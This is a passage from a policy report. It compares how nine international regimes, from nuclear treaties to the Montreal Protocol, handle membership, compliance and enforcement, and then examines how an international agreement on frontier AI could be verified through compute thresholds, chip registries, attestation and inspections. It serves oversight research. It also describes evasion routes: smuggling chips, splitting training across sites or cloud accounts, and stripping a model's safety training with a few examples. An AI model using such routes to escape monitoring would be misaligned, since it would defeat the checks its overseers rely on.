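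| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost none | A promise to share peaceful biology | Consensus, in practice |
| FATF | Costlier banking | Some training | Consensus |
| Basel accords | Possible loss of access to financial centres | A concession to Japan | Committee agreement, then national rules |
| Montreal Protocol | Loss of trade in the controlled chemicals | Multilateral Fund | Adjustments that bind every member |
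| Civil aviation | Loss of routes | Some technical help | Two-thirds vote, with a right to opt out |
| Nuclear power safety | Higher insurance premiums in the United States | Advice from peers | Agreement among companies or governments |

The last column of the next table is a judgment in every row.

| Regime | Do members stay in? | Do they keep the rules? | Is the risk lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
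| US-Russian arms treaties | No, the last treaty expired in 2026 | Mostly, with some serious breaches | Probably, while the limits lasted |
| NPT | Yes, except North Korea | Mostly | Probably |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Mostly, but not Syria | Yes, for declared stockpiles |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Unknown; the Soviet Union did not | Unclear |
| FATF | Yes | Mostly on paper | Little evidence |
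| Basel accords | Yes | Partly, and late | Probably a little |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Civil aviation | Yes | Unevenly | Yes, by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear power safety | Yes | Hard to tell from confidential reviews | Probably in the United States |

Keeping members is the easiest of the three tests. Every regime except the arms treaties has passed it, including the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members nobody checks for compliance. Only the Montreal Protocol clearly passes all three.

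### Seven explanations and their exceptions

Verification removes one reason for a government to refuse or leave a deal, the fear of being cheated, but it can't make the government want the deal. Wasil and colleagues conclude from their case studies that verification is essential, because inspections helped the nuclear and chemical treaties and the lack of them undermined the biological one. But New START lapsed despite having some of the most thorough verification of any treaty, and almost every country with international banks adopted the 1988 Basel accord, which had no international inspectors.

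Outside inspectors matter most where a government has no reason to look for violations itself. A bank supervisor has some reason to check a bank's capital, because it will have to deal with the consequences if the bank fails. Saddam Hussein's officials had no reason to report his secret nuclear programme. Even a supervisor with good reason to check may fail, as Japan's nuclear regulator did before Fukushima.

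Binding law is a weaker explanation for why regimes held. FATF's standards are not legally binding, yet they changed laws in countries that had ignored treaties on the same subject. The Soviet Union was turning anthrax and smallpox into weapons while it was legally bound by the Biological Weapons Convention. Binding law still makes some things easier. Members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, can tighten its limits quickly because they agreed in advance to be bound by later adjustments.

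We can't tell from these cases whether a regime needs a great power behind it, because the American government or American companies helped start all nine. Such backing was not enough for the Baruch Plan, which failed even though the United States proposed it, or for the biological treaty, which both superpowers supported. A regime can also last for a while after a great power loses enthusiasm for it, as Basel III has in Europe.

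Another common explanation is that a few suppliers are easier to control than many, which fits CFCs and nuclear equipment. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) adds that ozone-depleting substances had only a few modest uses and came from companies that also made other chemicals, while many fossil fuel companies sell almost nothing else. On this view, the CFC makers' ability to survive without CFCs mattered more than their small number. Just two countries, the United States and Russia, own most of the world's nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed on a new treaty. FATF deals with thousands of banks, but it has a chokepoint in the banks that handle dollar payments.

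The cost of being shut out of trade or finance swayed Thailand's parliament and probably South Korea's exporters. It has not swayed North Korea, which has little trade to lose, or Iran, which had already lost most of its access to foreign banks. The trade penalty in the chemical weapons treaty is too small to sway Egypt and Israel, which see their security at stake. The United States is hard to exclude from any system that relies on dollars.

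Side payments have a similar limit. They help a government that can't afford to comply, but are much less reliable with one that wants what the regime forbids. Russia wanted to comply but lacked the money, and it closed its CFC factories when other governments paid. North Korea accepted aid in 1994 but, according to the United States, went on to enrich uranium in secret.

Because the Montreal Protocol was easy to revise, its members could turn a 50 percent cut into a phase-out. The NPT has lasted since 1970 without amendment, but its members have changed the system around it through the Additional Protocol and the suppliers' export rules. Easy revision also makes rules easier to loosen. Basel II, which the Basel Committee adopted without any treaty procedure, revised the earlier rules to let banks use their own models to reduce the capital they had to hold.

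### Combinations that survive

None of these features explains success alone, but a few combinations have no clear counterexample among the cases. They suit different problems.

The Montreal Protocol has the best combination of measures against free-riding: a trade penalty for outsiders, money for poorer members, limits that members can tighten, and air sampling independent of governments' reports. Each part made up for a weakness in another. Money brought in China and India, which had little to fear from the trade penalty, and air samples revealed a violation that the official figures had missed. Basel began with a threat to market access but had no independent measure of a bank's risk, and banks exploited this for years.

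Inspections have worked best against states tempted to break the rules when a powerful country they depended on also pressed them to comply. IAEA inspections made secret nuclear programmes riskier, and American pressure stopped those in South Korea and Taiwan. Without such backing, inspectors found violations in North Korea and Iran but could not end them.

Market pressure combined with outside assessment can improve weak regulators, as in aviation and finance. It works better in aviation because anyone can count crashes. In finance, a government can satisfy FATF's assessors without reducing money laundering, because undetected laundering can't be counted.

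Agreements between rivals of similar strength work only if both sides want limits and each can check the other without exposing itself to attack. No outsider can punish either side. These agreements therefore break most easily, and they can end because one government changes its mind.

This result is limited, because nine regimes are too few to tell seven explanations apart and some negotiation that collapsed may have had every part of the Montreal combination.

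### What 224 studies found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns across many more treaties, using methods medical researchers use to combine clinical trials. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only 82 reported results in enough detail to combine, and these covered 53 multilateral treaties.

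Of the six policy areas the researchers compared, only trade and finance had treaties that consistently produced the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst result, as the studies associated it with more child labour. They associated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less child labour, which was one of the largest benefits found for any treaty.

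*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports a comparison of four features of treaties outside trade and finance: procedures for complaints, enforcement, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement was associated with better results. The summary defines enforcement as the ability of a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

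Reciprocity may explain why. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that trade agreements are exchanges of concessions, so a member that breaks its promise can lose what it received in return. A government that mistreats its own citizens takes nothing from other governments, and they would gain nothing by mistreating their own citizens in response.

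Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also did better, though Poirier and Hoffman call this pattern only suggestive. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier thinks the negotiations, and the contact between officials and news coverage they bring, may change behavior more than the law does. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already begun to change.

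*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan the team published in advance, listed comparisons by policy area, enforcement, number of countries and study design, so the researchers did not invent these comparisons after seeing the results. But the plan's examples of enforcement included naming and shaming, which makes its definition broader than the one Poirier gives. FATF's early blacklist would have fit the plan's definition more easily.

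The method also favours subjects with a lot of data. To compare results on subjects as different as tariffs and torture, the researchers converted each one into a Z-statistic, normally an effect divided by its standard error. Suppose that one treaty raises trade by 2 percent, with a standard error of 0.5, and another reduces violence by 20 percent, with a standard error of 12.5. Their scores are 4 and 1.6. The trade treaty looks like a clear success, while the other falls below the usual significance threshold of 1.96 even though its estimated effect is ten times larger. Economists have decades of yearly trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries, but nobody has similar data for nuclear weapons programmes.

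Poirier and Hoffman concede that some treaties in the other five areas may have lacked rigorous study. A treaty can also succeed even if the average result for its area is poor. *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article that cites the review, treats the Montreal Protocol as a notable exception among environmental treaties. (The article also says that the review analysed 250,000 agreements, which is roughly the number that exist.) Evaluations also depend on how success is defined. The NPT looks successful if judged by the number of nuclear-armed countries, but not if judged by the number of warheads its five nuclear states still have. Henrik Selin and Noelle Selin, whose lecture Talkova summarises, argue that competing interests as well as science shape such evaluations.

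The finding on enforcement has a further problem, because governments choose which treaties include penalties. They may accept penalties only where they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is, or add them where cheating is most tempting, which would make it look less effective. Statisticians disagree about how much such choices distort results even for a single treaty. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract states that would have behaved well anyway and still restrain them further, so evidence of one effect does not disprove the other.

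The review applies to only some of the regimes in this report, because it excludes agreements between two countries, such as New START, and FATF and Basel are not based on treaties. Its finding on oversight and transparency still fits several of the cases here, where inspectors found a violation and nothing happened.

### Room to escape and leave

In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2016) studied what treaties contain rather than what they achieve. She drew a random sample from the agreements that states register with the United Nations, so her figures are not skewed toward famous treaties. A little over half provide for monitoring, and about half have a procedure for settling disputes. In her theory, governments choose a treaty's provisions to suit the problem it addresses, so penalties should appear mainly where governments have an incentive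 to cheat.

Most agreements also allow governments to reconsider their commitments. Most have an end date, including more than 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. Koremenos found that 70 percent of the sample had withdrawal clauses and 19 percent had escape clauses, which let a member set aside an obligation without leaving the agreement. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had no end date, withdrawal clause or escape clause. She argues that such clauses make cooperation more stable, because a government that fears an unexpected burden will sign more readily if it can get relief. Notice periods and approval requirements make the clauses harder to abuse.

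New START had a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. Inspections had already stopped when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but the exchange of data ended anyway. An agreed procedure for suspension might have preserved some of that exchange, though a government at war might have ignored it. In aviation, states can notify the International Civil Aviation Organization where their rules differ from its standards, which serves as an escape clause.

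A treaty's written penalties are a poor guide to how it is enforced. By Koremenos's count, almost half of human rights agreements contain formal punishment provisions, a much larger share than among security agreements, yet Hoffman and colleagues found no overall benefit from human rights treaties. The NPT's text has no punishment provisions, while the International Coffee Agreements of the 1960s set out very detailed ones. Koremenos (2014) suggests that states may leave punishment out deliberately and rely on informal means. American officials put such informal pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, so a study that classified the NPT by its text alone would miss much of its enforcement.

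### Recurring failures

Enforcement tends to fail against powerful states. Simone notes in *Strong States' Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest* that strong states face minimal penalties for breaking treaties. *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* emphasises that, with no neutral enforcer, states have to punish violations themselves and bear the burden of doing so. Russia can veto penalties in the Security Council. The United States can ignore a bad FATF rating because other countries' banks need dollars. Moving decisions to a body without vetoes helps a little. The OPCW's members could name Syria as an attacker and suspend its rights, but they could not make it disarm. Powerful states do sometimes give way when complying requires little of them, as China apparently did over CFC-11.

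Consensus rules protect members from being outvoted, but they also let a single member block a decision. Three NPT review conferences in a row failed because of the consensus rule, and consensus would make it very hard for FATF to list Russia. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with military uses, Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists, according to Wasil and colleagues. Export lists go out of date as technology changes, so a country that wants weaker controls only has to keep blocking updates. The Montreal Protocol's unused voting rule gives its members some protection against such blocking.

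Governments and companies most often comply only on paper when the checker relies on documents they wrote themselves. Syria filed a declaration, banks filed risk estimates, and the United States passed a law on company ownership and then exempted nearly every company it covered. Independent evidence has exposed some gaps between paper and practice. Satellites photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar, air samples revealed the CFC-11, and simple leverage ratios predicted bank failures better than the banks' own risk-weighted ratios. All three kinds of evidence were crude, but the party being checked could not easily change the results.

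A regime also weakens when one side thinks the other has broken the bargain. Many countries without nuclear weapons think the nuclear states have ignored their promise to disarm. Russia abandoned START II when the United States left the ABM Treaty. Iran kept to the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal for about a year after the United States withdrew, then began to exceed them. These disputes are hard to settle because the promises were of different kinds, and inspectors who can weigh uranium have no similar way to measure whether a government is negotiating disarmament in good faith.

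A country's exit does the most damage when a regime has few members. The ABM and INF treaties ended when the United States left them, whereas the NPT continued after North Korea's withdrawal. The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change took effect on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. It removed one of the largest emitters but left the agreement in force. No country has left the Montreal Protocol, and one that did would lose trade in the controlled chemicals.

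### How long it took

The dates below run from the first serious proposal to the first rules in operation. Choosing the first serious proposal takes some judgment, and a different choice could change the start date in several rows by a few years.

| Regime | First serious proposal | First working rules | Time | Shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms limits | Baruch Plan, 1946 | SALT agreements, 1972 | 26 years | Hiroshima, 1945 |
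| NPT | Irish proposal at the UN, 1958 | 1970 | About 11 years | China's first nuclear test, 1964 |
| Biological weapons | British draft, 1969 | 1975, without inspectors | About 6 years | None |
| Chemical weapons | Separate talks, around 1970 | 1997 | About 27 years | Iraqi gas attacks, 1980s |
| Terrorist financing rules | September 2001 | October 2001 | 7 weeks | 11 September 2001 |
| Basel capital rules | Volcker's suggestion, 1984 | End of 1992 | About 8 years | Debt crisis, 1982 |
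| CFC limits | UN treaty talks, 1982 | Mid-1989 | About 7 years | Ozone hole, 1985 |
| Aviation standards | Chicago conference, 1944 | 1948 | Under 4 years | None |
| American nuclear operators | Spring 1979 | December 1979 | Under 9 months | Three Mile Island, 1979 |

The two fastest regimes needed no treaty. FATF's members could adopt standards at a meeting, and the American power companies could set up an institute without any parliament's approval. Leaving out inspectors also saves time. The biological treaty, which has no inspectors, took about 6 years, while the chemical treaty, which has them, took about 27, though the Cold War explains some of that difference.

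A shock helps a regime most when officials already have an institution or a draft to work with. In September 2001 FATF had existed for twelve years, and the UN had adopted a treaty against terrorist financing in 1999 that only a handful of countries had ratified. When the Security Council ordered states to cut off terrorists' funds after the attacks, it took much of the order's content from that treaty.

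Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States had a detailed plan for international control of atomic energy, but no agreement followed. The bomb gave one country a huge advantage and its rival an urgent reason to catch up, so its use showed the need for control but also made control harder to accept. The ozone hole, by contrast, benefited nobody. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after British scientists announced the hole, though talks were already under way and the negotiators left the hole out of them.

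A shock does not make governments accept rules that are very expensive to follow. After Fukushima, governments already had a nuclear safety convention and a specific amendment to consider, but countries with old reactors did not want to pay for upgrades and settled for a declaration.

Rules written in a hurry can also be hard to correct. FATF wrote its recommendation on charities within weeks of the attacks of 11 September and did not soften the wording until 2016.

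## What could be verified in frontier AI

Inspectors of missiles, plutonium and CFCs had something physical to count, but it is less obvious what an inspector would count in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train such a system by running vast amounts of text and other data through a program that gradually adjusts billions of numbers called weights. The finished model is a computer file containing those weights.

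Most proposals would have inspectors count compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply for training or running a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that electricity would be a worse measure because it has many other uses, and programs and data would be worse because they take up very little space. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for compute, which is that outsiders can detect the buildings and power it needs, suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and inspectors can measure the number of calculations.

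### Chips and data centres in 2026

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch them, and that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority. The chips also need a fast type of memory that comes almost entirely from three companies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia, the leading chip designer, has 73 times as much of this memory in 2026 as its Chinese competitor Huawei. It expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, so memory may not remain a chokepoint.

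Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The largest data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 in Tennessee has a capacity of 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene has 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft plans a site of 2,263 MW in Wisconsin for 2028.

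Epoch's researchers get these figures from satellite photographs, building permits and company statements. They can often estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment outside it. About 80 percent of the time, an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could easily be smaller than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says its database covers an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. A government with spies and sales records could find more.

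### A threshold in numbers

Proposed rules usually apply to models whose training took more than a certain number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP). The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is the common yardstick. In training it manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, some 40 percent of its top speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so:

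29,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest was proposed by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development. The table converts these and two official thresholds into numbers of chips.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | H100-class chips needed |
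|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Strictest treaty proposal | 1 for 29 days |
| 10²³ | Another treaty proposal | 29 for 100 days |
| 10²⁴ | Another treaty proposal | 290 for 100 days |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI's proposal, EU AI Act | 2,900 for 100 days |
| 10²⁶ | American order of 2023, since revoked | 29,000 for 100 days |

Inspectors could not enforce the lowest threshold by monitoring data centres, because a single chip in an office could cross it within a month. Even the highest threshold is small by the standards of 2026. A cluster of 29,000 H100s could reach it using roughly 40 MW, well below the 100 MW or so at which Epoch AI normally starts tracking a site. That cluster would be about 0.2 percent of the computing capacity operating at the end of 2025, which Epoch estimates was equivalent to 16 million H100s. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, could in principle reach the threshold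 in two and a half days.

Developers also find ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations, so the same threshold allows a more capable model each year, whereas the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium stays at 8 kg. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could match the capability of the 29,000-chip model with about 3,200 chips two years later.

The threefold figure is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent range of five to 14 months. After two years, the developer would need about 3,600 chips on the central estimate, and between 1,000 and 8,800 across the range.

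A single rate may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the measured gains came from methods that help large models much more than small ones. If so, a developer secretly training models on a small cluster would benefit less than the average rate suggests. Neither this study nor the earlier one covers the models of 2026, and both leave out much of what developers now do to improve a model after its main training.

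A treaty would therefore need to lower its threshold regularly, just as members of the Montreal Protocol tighten their limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering it whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. But each reduction brings more and smaller sites under inspection. Baker and colleagues conclude that controls probably can't keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. Inspectors could still watch the newest models and give governments time to prepare defences before others catch up.

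### Chips and plutonium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. The comparison works for some properties and fails for others.

| Property | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Radioactive, though shielding helps to hide them | Not radioactive, but large clusters need a lot of power and cooling |
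| Copying | Each bomb needs its own material | Each chip takes a factory to make, but a model is easy to copy |
| Civilian use | Limited, mostly in reactors and research | Very wide |
| Substitution | Very few other materials would work | Older chips, rival designs or more efficient programs |
| Shelf life | Half of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years | Probably three to six years of use |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that chips are more like centrifuges than like uranium, because they are the machines that make the product, and that they are harder than nuclear material to detect at ports. The trained model is the nearest equivalent of enriched uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium when it leaves a plant and follow it to the next one. If someone steals a model by copying it, the original is still there, so an inventory would not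 show a loss, and the owner can't get every copy back.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, like the missiles under New START. Inspectors don't have to estimate how many there are, as they do with plutonium stuck in a plant's pipes. But there are so many chips that a 1 percent error in the world's stock would be 160,000 H100-equivalents, enough for five simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

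Smugglers already exploit this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months before American prosecutors broke it up in December 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, which would be far too few for the 10²⁶ run today but more than enough for its equivalent two years later.

Substitution is also possible without smuggling. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's own chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power, but nearly three times what the 10²⁶ run requires.

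*Keep the Future Human* argues that chips are much easier to manage than uranium because manufacturers can build security features into them. This helps with future chips but does little about the millions already in use. If chips have a useful life of three to six years, as Epoch AI estimates, most of today's will have worn out or become obsolete by the early 2030s, so a rule that covers only new chips would gradually cover nearly all chips in use.

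### How inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework and divided verification into four checks: whether the developer trained and ran its declared models as it claimed, whether those models complied with the rules, whether the declared data centres were used for anything else, and whether there are any hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation at a declared site but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden one, the regime's chance of catching that government is only about 30 percent.

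Ansari rated 20 hardware measures as usable now, near-term, in need of research or speculative. The next table uses these ratings for the first four methods. The last two don't depend on hardware.

| Method | Readiness | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near-term | What a chip is doing, or where unregistered chips are |
| Hardware attestation (signed reports from the chips themselves) | Commercial versions exist; versions fit for a treaty need research | Whether someone built a secret weakness into the chip |
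| Data-centre inspection | Usable now | What the chips did before the inspectors came |
| Review of training records | Needs research | Training that nobody recorded |
| Embedded evaluators | Possible now, but untested as a check on a treaty | Projects that the company keeps from them |
| Whistleblowers | Usable now | That there is no violation when nobody reports one |

A chip registry would record each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard. To check a chip's registered location, a trusted server could send it a coded question and time the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 km from the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since the network may be congested. Ansari cites an estimate that a system of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million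 over several years.

Hardware attestation goes further by having the chip start only with approved software, record its work and sign the record with a secret key that the manufacturer put inside it. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic. But Ansari notes that existing features protect cloud customers from one another but not from an owner who can take the chip to a laboratory. The current versions he reviewed also could not cover many chips working together, as they do in frontier training.

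Ansari thinks perfect security is unnecessary as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with an IAEA seal. Even a government could not easily alter thousands of chips by hand, but it could more plausibly plant a weakness at the factory that affects every chip. China would therefore have to trust American-designed chips, or the United States would have to trust Huawei's, unless each could examine the other's designs. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching separate monitoring devices to existing chips, some to record the data passing between chips and others to measure power use. Both sides could vet these devices, but engineers have yet to build and test many of the parts.

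Physical inspection is much simpler. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that access to data centres can often make up for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could check a sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 percent of the chips at a site have been tampered with, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one tampered chip. Inspections could still be slow. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes the IAEA's estimate that checking the inventory of a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks.

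Inspectors can't tell by looking at a rack of servers whether it is training a model or forecasting the weather. Software can help by analysing power use and network traffic. In tests that Ansari cites, it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody was trying to fool it. If training is rare, software that accurate would still produce many false alarms. If ten of 1,000 large computing jobs are training runs and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind, it will flag nine or ten training runs and about 50 other jobs.

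Training records could settle such cases. A developer would save copies of the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used between them. The chips would send inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each copy, so that the developer couldn't change the records later. Inspectors would repeat the training for a few intervals on computers that both sides trust. If the result matches the next saved copy, the record is probably genuine. Researchers have not yet proved that these methods are secure, and a developer might design data that passes the test.

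Inspectors would also have to add up all the declared work and compare it with what the site could have done, much as the IAEA looks for material unaccounted for. The 10²⁶-operation run would use only about 2.5 percent of Colossus 2's capacity over 100 days, so inspectors could miss it if their total were off by more than that.

Embedded evaluators would be outside experts who work inside an AI company for long periods and can test its models before release. The American inspectors who lived outside the Votkinsk missile factory did something similar, but they only had to recognise a missile. Evaluators would have to judge what a model can do, and the science of testing for this is immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that tests can't certify a system as safe. Evaluators would still be useful, because a company would find it harder to ignore or conceal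 a dangerous result that they had seen.

Whistleblowing requires no new technology, and a defector did more than any inspector to reveal the Soviet biological weapons programme. Baker and colleagues caution that its value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1 percent chance a year of reporting it. The chance of at least one report within a year is then 63 percent if 100 people know and 18 percent if 20 do. Each person would be less likely to report a violation in a country that imprisons leakers.

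Ansari's main finding is that the hardware measures most useful for a treaty are mostly the least ready, with physical inspection the main exception. Counters that securely measure a chip's calculations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, so if work began now, they would be in wide use between about 2031 and 2034. In Ansari's scenarios, today's concentration of chipmaking erodes between 2032 and 2036. The ratings of these measures are one researcher's reading of published work, and governments may have secret projects that are further along.

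### Splitting up, copying and running models

Developers may not need one large site. Ansari reports that some start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. One project's computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic hard to recognise. These models were much smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can scale that far. If it can, a developer could split the 29,000 chips among ten sites that each draw about 4 MW, no more than many ordinary data centres. It could also rent chips from several cloud companies and stay below each one's reporting limit, just as money launderers split up deposits to avoid reports.

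Inspecting training does little to control a model once its developer has published the weights, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and change it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a commercial model with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. That model's weights were secret, so keeping weights private isn't enough to protect safety training if customers can retrain the model. Ansari cites an estimate that more extensive changes usually take less than 1 percent of the original compute. For the 10²⁶ model, that is at most 290 chips for 100 days.

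Gomes opposes restricting open-weight models, because countries without large data centres depend on them and would turn to unsupervised sources. Gomes would rather build safeguards into the chips. Such safeguards could work for new chips in data centres, but many open models already run on home computers, which no treaty is likely to cover. Any check on an open-weight model therefore has to happen before its release.

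A rule about training also doesn't cover the compute used to run models, which is a growing share of the total as more people use AI and newer models do more calculation before they answer. That extra calculation can make a model more capable without further training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI uses this computing power both for research and to serve about a billion people, and can move chips from one use to the other.

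Running a model can be dangerous in itself. Suppose that each word fragment takes two operations for each of a model's 200 billion weights, that each copy of the model produces 50 fragments a second, and that chips work at a quarter of their training speed. The 29,000 chips could run about 145,000 copies at once. An inspector who confirmed only that nobody was training a model there would miss this. A developer can also train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold.

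### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

AI companies have more to lose from inspection than most chemical companies, because a thief who copies the weights has the whole product. Baker and colleagues propose a remedy similar to managed access at a chemical plant. The developer would send its encrypted model, and the inspectors their encrypted tests, to a sealed computer whose program both had examined in advance. The program would run the tests and report only whether the model passed. The inspectors would not see the weights, and the developer would not see the test questions, so it couldn't prepare the model for them.

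Reporting only a pass or fail for each test reveals very little about a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits of information, while each result is a single bit, so 1,000 tests could reveal no more than 1,000 bits. The method protects ideas much less well than weights. A discovery that halves the cost of training might fit into one sentence, which an embedded evaluator or an inspector interviewing engineers could remember.

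Military secrets are harder to protect. Governments should be able to tolerate revealing where their data centres are. Satellites can already see the largest ones, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases. Revealing what the computers do would be harder to accept if they are used to plan military operations or break codes. A monitoring device attached to such a computer could also be used to spy on it or sabotage it. Governments would probably ask to exempt their military data centres, but each of those could hold the 29,000 chips that the inspectors were looking for.

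## Proposed and existing AI institutions that borrow from these regimes

Many people who want international rules for AI start from nuclear weapons. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman often cites the IAEA when people ask him how to regulate AI, and CIA director John Ratcliffe has drawn the same comparison. Both examples come from a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that warns against using the nuclear system as a template, summarised in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*.

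### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

According to the essay, AI is harder to control than nuclear material because models are easy to copy, private companies build them, and almost every industry can use them. The nuclear record is also less impressive than it looks. Sweden and Switzerland dropped their weapons projects because of the cost, Argentina and Brazil after they returned to democracy, and Libya under American and British pressure. The essay also credits Israeli air strikes with ending Iraq's programme, which is doubtful, since Iraq went on to build the secret plants that inspectors found in 1991. Even without that example, an AI treaty that copied the text of the NPT would lack much of what held these countries back.

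In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published by War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. She thinks the comparison is a useful warning about giving one person so much responsibility, but it fails in another respect, because the harm from a released model comes later, through the people who misuse it. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis rejected the nuclear model earlier, in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), written for the research institute Chatham House. LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is more urgent than an international framework.

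*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and finds that many of their lessons don't depend on the two technologies being alike. One work concludes from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject any proposal that locks in one country's lead. In another, Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, so an AI developer can't count on a long lead in which to work on safety. Jeffrey Ding studied American efforts to share nuclear safety technology and found that sharing more complex technology required more trust, because explaining it could expose secrets.

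Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. The review therefore shows what people have learned from the comparison but not how often it has misled them.

Belfield (2024) defends the comparison more directly in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He argues that training a frontier model takes so much visible and expensive equipment that governments need to watch only five to ten companies. The supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Belfield admits that his proposals would make much less sense if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training over many sites. He also expected to build on American reporting rules that the government has since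 revoked. He now works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that the agency he proposes would supervise.

The critics mostly object to copying nuclear institutions, while Hatz mostly defends studying them, so they disagree less than they seem to. Their debate leaves out finance and aviation, which have influenced some of the more practical designs for AI institutions.

### The main designs

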